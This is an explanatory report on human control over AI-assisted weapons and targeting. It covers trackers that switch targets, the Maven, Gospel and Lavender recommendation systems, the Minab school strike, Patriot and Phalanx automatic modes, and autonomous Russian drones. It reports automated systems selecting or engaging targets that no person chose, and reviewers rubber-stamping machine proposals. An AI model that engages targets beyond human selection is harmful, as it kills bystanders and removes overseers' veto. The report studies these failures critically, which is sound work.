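A more accurate weapon also hits wrongly chosen targets more often. Suppose soldiers attack 100 objects and have misidentified five of them. With a hit rate of 20%, they will on average hit 19 correct targets and one wrong one. With a hit rate of 80%, they will hit 76 correct targets and four wrong ones. The share of hits that are mistakes stays at 5%, but the number quadruples. An army could avoid this increase by attacking less often, since it would need only 25 attacks to hit the same 19 correct targets. If it attacks as often as before, or more often because each success takes fewer attacks, it will hit more wrong targets.

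Better aim also removes chances to notice a mistake. A pilot who misses has to send another drone and look at the target again. Let h be the chance that an attack hits and r the chance that a fresh look after a miss reveals the mistake. If the pilot keeps attacking until one or the other happens, then:

chance of hitting the wrong target = h / (h + (1 − h) × r)

Suppose a pilot picks the wrong target and takes a fresh look after each miss before firing again. If each look reveals the mistake one time in ten, a pilot with a 20% hit rate will eventually hit the wrong target 71% of the time. With an 80% hit rate, this rises to 98%.

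On the other hand, a shot that misses a correctly identified enemy may kill a bystander, so a sight that withholds poorly aimed shots should reduce such deaths. Whether aiming assistance reduces the total number of people wrongly hit depends on whether stray shots or misidentified targets cause more of the harm, and the published tests of these sights and drones don't measure either.

Designers cannot easily fix this by having the drone check the pilot's choice. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a person, but that nobody has solved how to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

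### When the tracker switches to another object

The machine can lose the object that the person chose and follow another. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels, which can become unrecognisable when a vehicle drives through shadow or behind trees. Newer software is designed to recognise the vehicle itself, but it also makes mistakes. A Ukrainian developer quoted in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* said that trees can confuse the algorithms and that the software sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check automatic locks.

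They can do so only while they have a picture. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 100 km/h needs 36 seconds to arrive. In that time, a truck moving at 50 km/h covers 500 metres and may pass several other vehicles. The M157 has no tracker that could switch to another object. A SMASH user may see the box jump to another object and release the trigger, but a drone pilot who has lost the link can neither see the switch nor call off the strike. Public accounts describe unreliable locks but do not appear to document a strike on the wrong object after a switch. Such a strike could easily go unrecorded because the pilot might never see it.

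Suppose a pilot marks a military truck and then loses the link. The truck passes behind some trees, and the drone hits a bus. If the tracker simply drifted from one patch of pixels to another, the strike could be described as the pilot's decision badly carried out, like a bullet that ricochets. That description fits less well if the software lost the truck, searched the picture for vehicles and selected the bus as the best match, because the software then chose the target. US policy counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target, but no person had selected the bus. In this second case, the attack on the bus was an automatic engagement, even though the pilot was using an aiming aid.

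The pilot knew the link could fail and saw the bus on the road, so locking on risked the passengers' lives, possibly recklessly, but it still wasn't a decision to attack them. The answer changes if the link survives and the pilot watches the drone turn towards the bus without trying to correct it, because the pilot then has a veto, however brief, and has chosen not to use it.

If the link is down, the people who came closest to choosing the bus are those who decided whether a drone that loses its target should break off or look for something similar. Suppose trackers lose the target in 100 of 1,000 approaches, and a search finds the right vehicle again in 90 of those cases and a wrong one in ten. Breaking off would prevent the ten false engagements but also the 90 successful attacks. A commander might accept the risk of searching on a road that only enemy forces use, because most of the ten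 wrong vehicles would also be military. If the road also carried civilian traffic, the same setting could kill a busload of people whom no one had chosen to attack.

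## Engagement recommendation: the machine proposes and a person approves

In engagement recommendation, the machine first proposes a target and a person then decides whether to attack it, which is the reverse of the order with an aiming aid. Military writers call software that makes such proposals a decision-support system. The value of the person's approval depends on what they can check without the software and how much time they have to do so.

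The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and runs on software from the data company Palantir. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Some users never plan a strike, since the system also handles other work, such as sharing intelligence with allies. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones.

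### What the reviewer can check at each step

The software first combines data, which in Iran included radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was already feeding 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. A reviewer can look at the drone video or satellite picture behind a proposal, but will find it much harder to notice a report that the software failed to connect with the site, or a database entry that nobody has updated for ten years.

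Next, computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. This step offers the best chance of an independent check, because a person can see whether the box contains a truck. But the analyst is less likely to notice a truck that has no box, and the picture may not show who is inside. The software also does worse in conditions such as bad weather, where Maven's accuracy dropped below 30%, less than half its overall rate, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army developed the system, soldiers recount noticing that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed and working with its developers to improve it.

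Software can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing whether the people in it are fighters, as a 2019 strike in Syria shows. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a survivor, Barakat, told NPR he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

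Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have added another kind of proposal. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. A reviewer can see at a glance whether a box drawn on an image contains a truck, but if the proposal is that the movements of many trucks suggest a missile unit, the reviewer would have to either go back through a large number of detections or trust the summary.

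The next step is to rank the candidate targets and match them with weapons. Maven's algorithm can rank the available aircraft or batteries by distance, fuel and time to strike. A planner can call a unit to confirm that its aircraft is ready, but may never look at a target that the software ranked 400th. A poor match usually wastes time or a weapon, but it can also kill bystanders if the warhead is larger than the target requires.

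Finally, the request goes up the chain of command for approval. Each officer can question the analyst, ask for another drone pass or consult a lawyer. But if three officers all rely on the same database entry labeling the target a "command post", their reviews are in effect one check.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim for Maven comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the one used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison, which comes from exercises against practice targets, concerns efficiency and does not show whether the smaller cell chose the right targets as often as the larger one.

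Another account gives a smaller saving. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps' work on Maven, said the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising The Economist. Both figures could be right, since planning a whole campaign involves far more than running a targeting cell.

Much of the saving may come from work other than judging targets. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If that held for the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people doing nothing else. Twenty people freed from gathering data could do a third as much. The time available for judgement would then have fallen by two-thirds, while the number of staff fell by 99%. This is only an illustration,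 because Cukor's percentages were a rough description of the old way of working.

Army leaders want units to work even faster and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss.

### The time available for each target

The average time for reviewing a proposal is easy to calculate:

time per target = reviewers × hours ÷ recommendations

The table starts with an invented team that has an hour for each target, then increases the number of recommendations.

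| Reviewers | Hours worked | Recommendations to review | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 160 | 1 hour |
| 20 | 8 | 1,600 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 8 | 8,000 | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 1 hour |

The increases are consistent with officials' accounts. CSIS cites an anonymous official who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Hvylya, drawing on an extract from Manson's book, describes a rise from 100 to 5,000 targets a day. The 72-second row applies the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour to a cell of 20 people.

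Reviewers have 72 seconds per target only if all 20 people do nothing but review and only one of them looks at each target. If one commander has to approve all 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision gets 3.6 seconds.

Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes. The reviewer opens the original image, finds out when it was taken, looks for civilians nearby and asks someone with a different source. Twenty people can make 480 such checks in an eight-hour shift. If the software proposes more targets than that, the rest have to wait, be refused or go through with less scrutiny. If commanders measure success by the number of strikes, less scrutiny is the most likely result.

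An army can avoid this by adding reviewers, but it gives up some of the savings in staff. It can also raise the software's threshold so that fewer proposals come through, but it will then miss some real targets. Or it can divide the review time unevenly. If 1,200 of 1,600 proposals are tanks in open desert that need only a minute each, the team has 21 minutes for each of the other 400. This works only if the proposals are sorted correctly. If the software does the sorting, a wrong database entry could put a school among the one-minute cases.

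Starting earlier also gives reviewers more time. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to CSIS. In that time, twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have had almost 29 minutes for each target, and a single approver 86 seconds. But public accounts do not give the real number of reviewers, and planners may have examined many of the targets well before the war, so the pace of the strikes is weak evidence that review was hasty. Early review carries a different risk, because a building's use may have changed in the months since it was checked, however carefully.

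Approval can become a habit even when there is time to check. Writing in Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, compares the problem to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. It stopped so often with unclear error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Six patients received overdoses, and three died. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Experiments have also found that people sometimes follow wrong automated advice. Reviewers need enough time to check a recommendation, but having that time does not guarantee a useful review.

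### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most heated argument about review time concerns two Israeli systems. Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said a machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war, which is about 730 times the earlier rate, and that the military attacked half of them.

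In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the military knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

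If all these figures applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught errors involving women but none involving men, however long the officer spent on it, because it did not test whether a man had been marked correctly, which was what the officer most needed to know.

Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty officers could complete the longer review in eight 40-hour weeks. An army of Israel's size could therefore have spent longer reviewing the list, at least for people it did not need to attack at once.

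The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Later reporting has also cast doubt on the 20-second figure. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) judge that the early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They cite Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation for the Washington Post, and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required. But Dwoskin's sources also said that, at the start of the war, the military cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier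 told her that some troops had not corroborated the predictions at all.

These accounts may partly describe different stages of review. An officer could spend 20 seconds on the final approval whether or not an analyst had already spent hours on the file. Practice may also have varied between units and periods. The public evidence does not establish a typical review time or an error rate for the people Israel attacked. The criticism that commanders accepted weaker confirmation is better supported, and weaker confirmation would have increased the number of mistakes even if officers took their time.

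### The Minab school strike

The most serious known error in the 2026 war with Iran came on its first day, February 28, when two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and US databases still listed it as a Guards facility, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that public images contradicted this listing, showing separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. The US military had also recorded that the site was a school, but the people preparing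 the strike missed the note, according to The Decoder's summary of a report on the military's disconnected databases.

*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Reuters, in Ynetnews, 2026) reports that UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes in this strike and in another on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd. The investigators concluded that US forces had acted recklessly before both strikes. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission also rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. The attackers had aimed at the school building, so the mistake was in identifying the target, not in guiding the missile.

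As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its own findings. According to a CNN report on KEYT's website, investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and officials then wanted to look further into failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings' release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military has not formally accepted responsibility, although Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

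Accounts of AI's part in the strike on an Iranian school have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the inquiry blamed several things, including outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report, but its headline mentions only AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

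These accounts are compatible if people left a wrong entry in the database, Maven turned it into a proposal and the reviewers relied on the result. There is good evidence that the data were out of date, but the claims that Maven recommended the site and that reviewers relied on the recommendation rest on unnamed officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry. Nothing public shows whether anyone looked at a recent image of the site before approving the strike, or whether the same staff would have caught the mistake without Maven. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but his statement doesn't establish what that person knew.

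A better check, comparing 1,000 planned targets with current public imagery, would have taken about 167 hours at ten minutes each, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. It would not have found every mistake, since many civilian buildings look unremarkable from above, but a playground was visible at this site.

### Plans written in seconds

Software can also propose how to carry out an attack by drafting a course of action, a plan that matches aircraft and weapons to a task. The US Air Force compares software with human planners on the same simulated battle problems in trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

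In the second trial, in 2025, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced about 30 times as many options as the human teams. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need five hours per problem, so in practice the software has to select the few that the officer sees.

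Many options are of little use if they would fail. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said in September 2025 that the machine's plans were not all viable. Some of the errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. The third trial had better results:

| | Human teams | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce options | About 19 minutes | Up to 90% less |
| Options judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97%, for the best program |

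The comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best program against the human teams' overall result, but the gap is still large. If an officer looks at three options whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one is invalid is about 9% with the best program and 89% with the human teams. The trials tested attack planning, and a plan can be valid even if its target is a school that a database wrongly lists as a barracks.

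Faster planning can give people more time to review. Suppose a missile launcher will move in 20 minutes. Cutting planning from 19 minutes to two leaves 18 minutes to check the target instead of one. But the commander could use the saved time to attack nine more launchers, and then each check would be as short as before.

### What these systems do better

Cooper made the official case for AI in the Iran campaign in March 2026, saying that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI could shorten work from hours or days to seconds. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but gives no accuracy measurements to support this. Still, there are good reasons to think such systems could prevent some errors.

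Systems such as Maven let a reviewer consult more sources. Before Maven, analysts sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places, and a busy analyst could easily skip one. A single map that shows friendly troops and civilian areas as well as suspected enemies makes it easier to notice that a target is next to a hospital. This benefit depends on the information being in the system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that much of the data that similar tools would need for ammunition supply and air planning sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

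Software can also warn people faster. After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. A warning could reach a reviewer in seconds, and the checks would cover every target on the list, including those that nobody had time to examine closely. Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, so the same mistake may return unless an analyst fixes the entry. No public test shows how many wrong targets the new checks catch.

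Finally, these systems can record each decision. Maven already carries requests through the chain of command and can store assessments of the damage. A similar log could show which images an approver opened, how old they were and how long the approver looked at them. This would also help a court or inquiry judge the approver's conduct. Such logs could largely settle whether Israeli officers took 20 seconds or much longer to review a proposal. An army could publish the typical review time and the share of proposals its officers refused without naming any targets.

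## Systems that engage without a further human decision

In automatic engagement, the machine fires without anyone approving the shot. Armed forces adopted it to defend ships and bases against missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to confer. Some newer drones use it to attack, flying into an area and searching for a target.

### The modes of Patriot and Aegis

Patriot and Aegis crews can choose how much of the work the computer does. The table, based on a comparison by Kahn and colleagues, starts with the most manual modes. An Aegis "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can switch on. SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's interceptor.

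| The computer's part | The crew's part | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Identifies each track and orders each shot | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Also identifies tracks | Orders each shot | Automatic identification | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines |
| Also picks out threats to engage | Orders each shot | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine |
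| Also fires at threats that meet set criteria | Can halt an engagement | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine |

A single switch changes the Patriot air defense system from semi-automatic to automatic engagement, with the same radar, computer and missiles. In automatic mode, the battery no longer holds fire if the operator fails to respond.

Suppose the software flags 100 tracks, 90 of them real attackers. The operator fails to respond in time to one alarm in ten and judges the rest correctly. In semi-automatic mode, where the battery fires only if the operator approves, nine attackers get through and no harmless aircraft are fired at. In automatic mode, where the battery fires unless the operator stops it, it engages all 90 attackers and one harmless aircraft. If only ten of the 100 tracks are attackers, semi-automatic mode lets one through, while automatic mode fires at nine harmless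 aircraft. The better mode therefore depends on the share of flagged tracks that are attackers, which can change during a war even if the mode setting does not.

The Army and Navy have used similar equipment differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which an operator can influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

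### Logic borrowed from nuclear missile defence

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it. An engineer at the main contractor once told him, in answer to a question, that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard. Safeguard was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. The United States deployed it briefly in the 1970s and then gave it up under an arms treaty.

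Once Safeguard's operators gave permission to start, its computer would run most of the battle. Hawley thinks this suited its job, which was to fight "the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon" at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, most objects falling towards the United States from that height would have been warheads or decoys, so the base rate of hostile objects would have been very high. Wasting an interceptor would also have mattered little compared with leaving a city undefended.

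Patriot covers lower airspace, where airliners and returning friendly jets may fly at the same time as enemy missiles. Hawley calls its engagement logic "brittle" in these conditions, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against conventional aircraft, and the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use it. The mode stayed in the equipment because it was already available and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

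This guidance lost its force after upgrades that began in 1988 let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because those engagements were too complex and too short for a person to direct each step. Some crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but no battery shot one down, and Hawley says the Army came home with unwarranted trust in the mode. In 1992, he warned against relying on it. Eleven years later, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq.

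The story about Safeguard rests on one engineer's answer to one question. The evidence that the logic fitted Patriot's airspace badly is stronger, because it also includes the early studies and the Army's original instructions.

### How long a supervisor has

The time available for a veto starts with the warning time:

warning time = detection range ÷ speed

A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, arrives about 67 seconds after radar detects it at 20 km. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in 22 seconds. A stronger radar may not help a ship much, because a missile skimming the waves can stay below the horizon until it is 20 or 30 km away.

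The supervisor gets only part of this time. In the invented example below, the computer takes six seconds to form a track and classify it. The interceptor has to hit the missile at least 3 km from the ship, and it takes four seconds to fly that far.

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time from 20 km | 67 | 22 |
| Missile's last 3 km, too close for an interception | −10 | −3 |
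| Tracking and classification | −6 | −6 |
| Interceptor's flight | −4 | −4 |
| **Longest possible veto window** | **47** | **9** |
| Reading the display and pressing a button | −5 | −5 |
| Left for checking anything | 42 | 4 |

A supervisor with 42 seconds might call another ship or repeat the IFF query, but one with four seconds has time for little more than another look at the same display.

The system also has to hold fire until the window ends, so that the supervisor can use all of it. If it fires as soon as it has classified the track, the supervisor can only try to abort the interceptor in flight. But waiting leaves less time for a second shot, which the crew may need if the first one misses. If it takes two seconds to notice the miss and launch another interceptor, leaving time for that shot cuts the window for the slower missile from 47 to about 38 seconds. Against the faster missile,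 a second interceptor would arrive too late even if the system fired the first one immediately.

When several missiles arrive together, the supervisor has to divide attention among them. If each response takes five seconds, one person can respond to nine of the slower missiles or one of the faster ones. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the supervisor can check two of the slower missiles and none of the faster ones. The supervisor could stop the whole system with a single button, but that would also let the real missiles through.

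Hawley accepts a high level of automation for saturation attacks, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once and could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. He warns that supervisors can trust the machine too little as well as too much, and can restrict it when it needs to operate freely.

The same argument is much weaker for ordinary aircraft. A jet flying at 250 metres per second takes nearly seven minutes to arrive if the radar detects it at 100 km. A crew could usually let the computer engage ballistic missiles automatically and still approve every shot at an aircraft. But which rule applies depends on how the computer classifies the target. If the computer labels a jet as a missile, the crew sees a threat with seconds to impact and may skip the checks that would have exposed the mistake.

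Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defences would be exempt. In the example above, five seconds is just enough to read the display and press the button. With that exemption, the rule would mostly affect attack weapons, which can often wait much longer. A drone that has lost its radio link could not meet such a requirement however long it waited.

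### Phalanx, the ship's last defence

Phalanx combines a radar, a computer and a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun on one mount. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* describes it as the innermost layer of a warship's defences, effective to about a mile. A missile covers that mile in just over five seconds at 300 metres per second and in less than two at 900, so the decision left to the crew is when to put the gun in automatic mode.

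Leaving the Phalanx out of automatic mode can be dangerous. In 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the Phalanx in standby at about 21:08, the first missile hit at 21:09, and the second hit 20 to 30 seconds later. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* reports that the captain said the gun had been in a manual mode and he could not switch it to automatic in time. Investigators were also asking why the ship had not detected the missile, so automatic mode alone might not have saved the ship.

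Phalanx has also hit friendly ships and aircraft. During a gunnery exercise off the US coast in October 1989, fire from USS El Paso's Phalanx killed an officer aboard USS Iwo Jima. Official findings support describing only one of the two better-known accidents as a case of a machine choosing the wrong target, though both are often described that way.

On February 25, 1991, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island when Iraq fired an anti-ship missile. Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. The Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett then fired a short burst at the chaff. GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Pentagon account, confirms that the gun was in automatic engagement mode and attributes the incident to a malfunction. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds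 hit the battleship, one of which went through thin metal and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

The Pentagon account does not identify the part that malfunctioned. A component may have failed, or the gun may have correctly applied its criteria to a cloud that resembled a target. If the gun worked correctly, repairing it would not have prevented a repeat. Its bullets reached Missouri two to three miles away, well beyond the distance at which Phalanx can reliably stop a missile, so limiting what the gun aims at does not keep its bullets from hitting something else.

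On June 4, 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri accidentally shot down a US Navy A-6 Intruder that was towing a target for gunnery practice. The destroyer's crew locked on to the aircraft instead of the target, according to Newdick (2021) in *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer rescued them.

Japan's Defense Agency found that the gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reported that the head of Japan's navy also ruled out mechanical failure. Neither article gives the gun's mode. Even if the Phalanx gun selected the aircraft itself,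 it did so after a person had ordered it to fire too early.

The short tow cable left little room for error. According to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996), a Japanese defence official said the target was on a 100-yard cable, while such targets typically fly as much as three miles behind the aircraft. At 200 metres per second, a jet and a target 100 yards behind it pass the same point less than half a second apart, and the gun was firing 50 rounds a second.

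### Weapons that search for targets

Phalanx and Patriot engage objects that approach the place they defend. An object's speed and course are therefore evidence of a threat, and the crew is usually nearby. A searching weapon goes to where its targets may be. A parked truck has no speed or course to indicate a threat, so the weapon has to identify it mainly by its appearance or the signals it emits.

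The Israeli Harpy, an early example, circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters. Military air-defence radars emit fairly distinctive signals, so such a weapon is less likely than a drone looking for trucks to mistake a civilian object for its target. But the signal does not show whether the radar stands in an empty field or next to a block of flats.

Newer drones that search for targets use cameras and machine-learning software to recognize them. According to ARI's paper, engineers can trace why the fixed rules of Aegis or Patriot led to a shot, but machine-learning software can fail without warning in unfamiliar surroundings, as a model trained on overhead images of Houston would in Russia or Germany.

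ARI considers jamming the best military argument for weapons that engage without a further human decision, since they can keep operating when they lose the link to their operators. But without that link, nobody can call off a mistaken attack.

### Autonomous attacks up to late 2026

The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

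The experts found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It contained a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted data, including pictures of the terrain that the drone could use to stay on course. The experts said its code also showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and choose a final target there, such as a propane tank.

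The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody could steer or recall the drone, but not that it chose a target, since a drone can also fly to a fixed point without help. The evidence for target selection is the code, and the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it. Reporters photographed Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its Jetson Orin, a computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars.

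The drone apparently never reached its target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded there. The deaths are therefore poor evidence of how often such software misidentifies objects. A more accurate drone might have killed more people by hitting the tanks. Kate Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths.

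The term "fully autonomous" in the title of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) fits the end of the flight better than the whole attack. People chose the petrol station and chose to train the software on propane tanks, then left the drone to find a tank and strike it.

Other cases are less certain. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, and nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The module could run recognition software, but it could also help the missile navigate, so its presence does not show that the missile picks its targets.

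In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had selected a target on its own and killed a person.

Most AI guidance in the war in Ukraine still helps a drone hit a target that an operator has already picked. The public record supports the conclusion that autonomous target selection has reached combat, but it has far too little evidence to estimate an error rate.

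### Decisions made before launch

In November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). If nobody can recall a weapon after launch, people have to exercise that control beforehand. They can limit where and for how long it searches, and what kinds of object it may attack.

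Each limit affects the expected number of false alarms:

expected false alarms = (harmless objects present + arrivals per hour × hours) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a group of drones searches 10 square kilometres that contain 100 civilian vehicles, with 50 more arriving each hour. The software mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. The table shows what happens as the commander adds limits one at a time. It assumes that traffic is spread evenly and that searching only for tanks cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%.

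| Area | Time | Permitted targets | Civilian vehicles seen | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 6 hours | Any military vehicle | 400 | 4 |
| 1 km² | 6 hours | Any military vehicle | 40 | 0.4 |
| 1 km² | 1 hour | Any military vehicle | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 km² | 1 hour | Tanks only | 15 | 0.015 |

The limits also make the drones less useful. An enemy missile launcher may leave the small area before the drones arrive, and drones that search only for tanks will ignore it even if it stays. A commander who wants to find more targets has a reason to loosen the limits, especially without a good count of the civilians in the area.

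Defensive systems work within similar limits. People set the criteria for Aegis's Auto-Special doctrine before a threat appears, based on their judgement of what a threat to the ship looks like. A crew can also limit how long the doctrine is active by switching it on as missiles approach and off when they have passed. The crew can check the current air picture when making that choice and reverse the decision a minute later.

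A commander launching drones that have no communications link has to predict what will be in the search area over the next hour. If 500 cars carrying families away from the fighting enter the one-square-kilometre area during that time, the expected number of false alarms in a search for any military vehicle rises from 0.15 to about five. The commander would have no way to cancel the attack, even after seeing the cars on another drone's video.

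## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, according to the Defense Science Board, but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Between March 23 and April 2, 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets that the computer had labelled as missiles, and a US fighter attacked a Patriot radar.

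The Army's inquiry reports are classified. The best public evidence is a British summary of the first shootdown and two papers by Hawley, who led a follow-up study for the Army and drew on the classified files.

### A Tornado labelled as a missile

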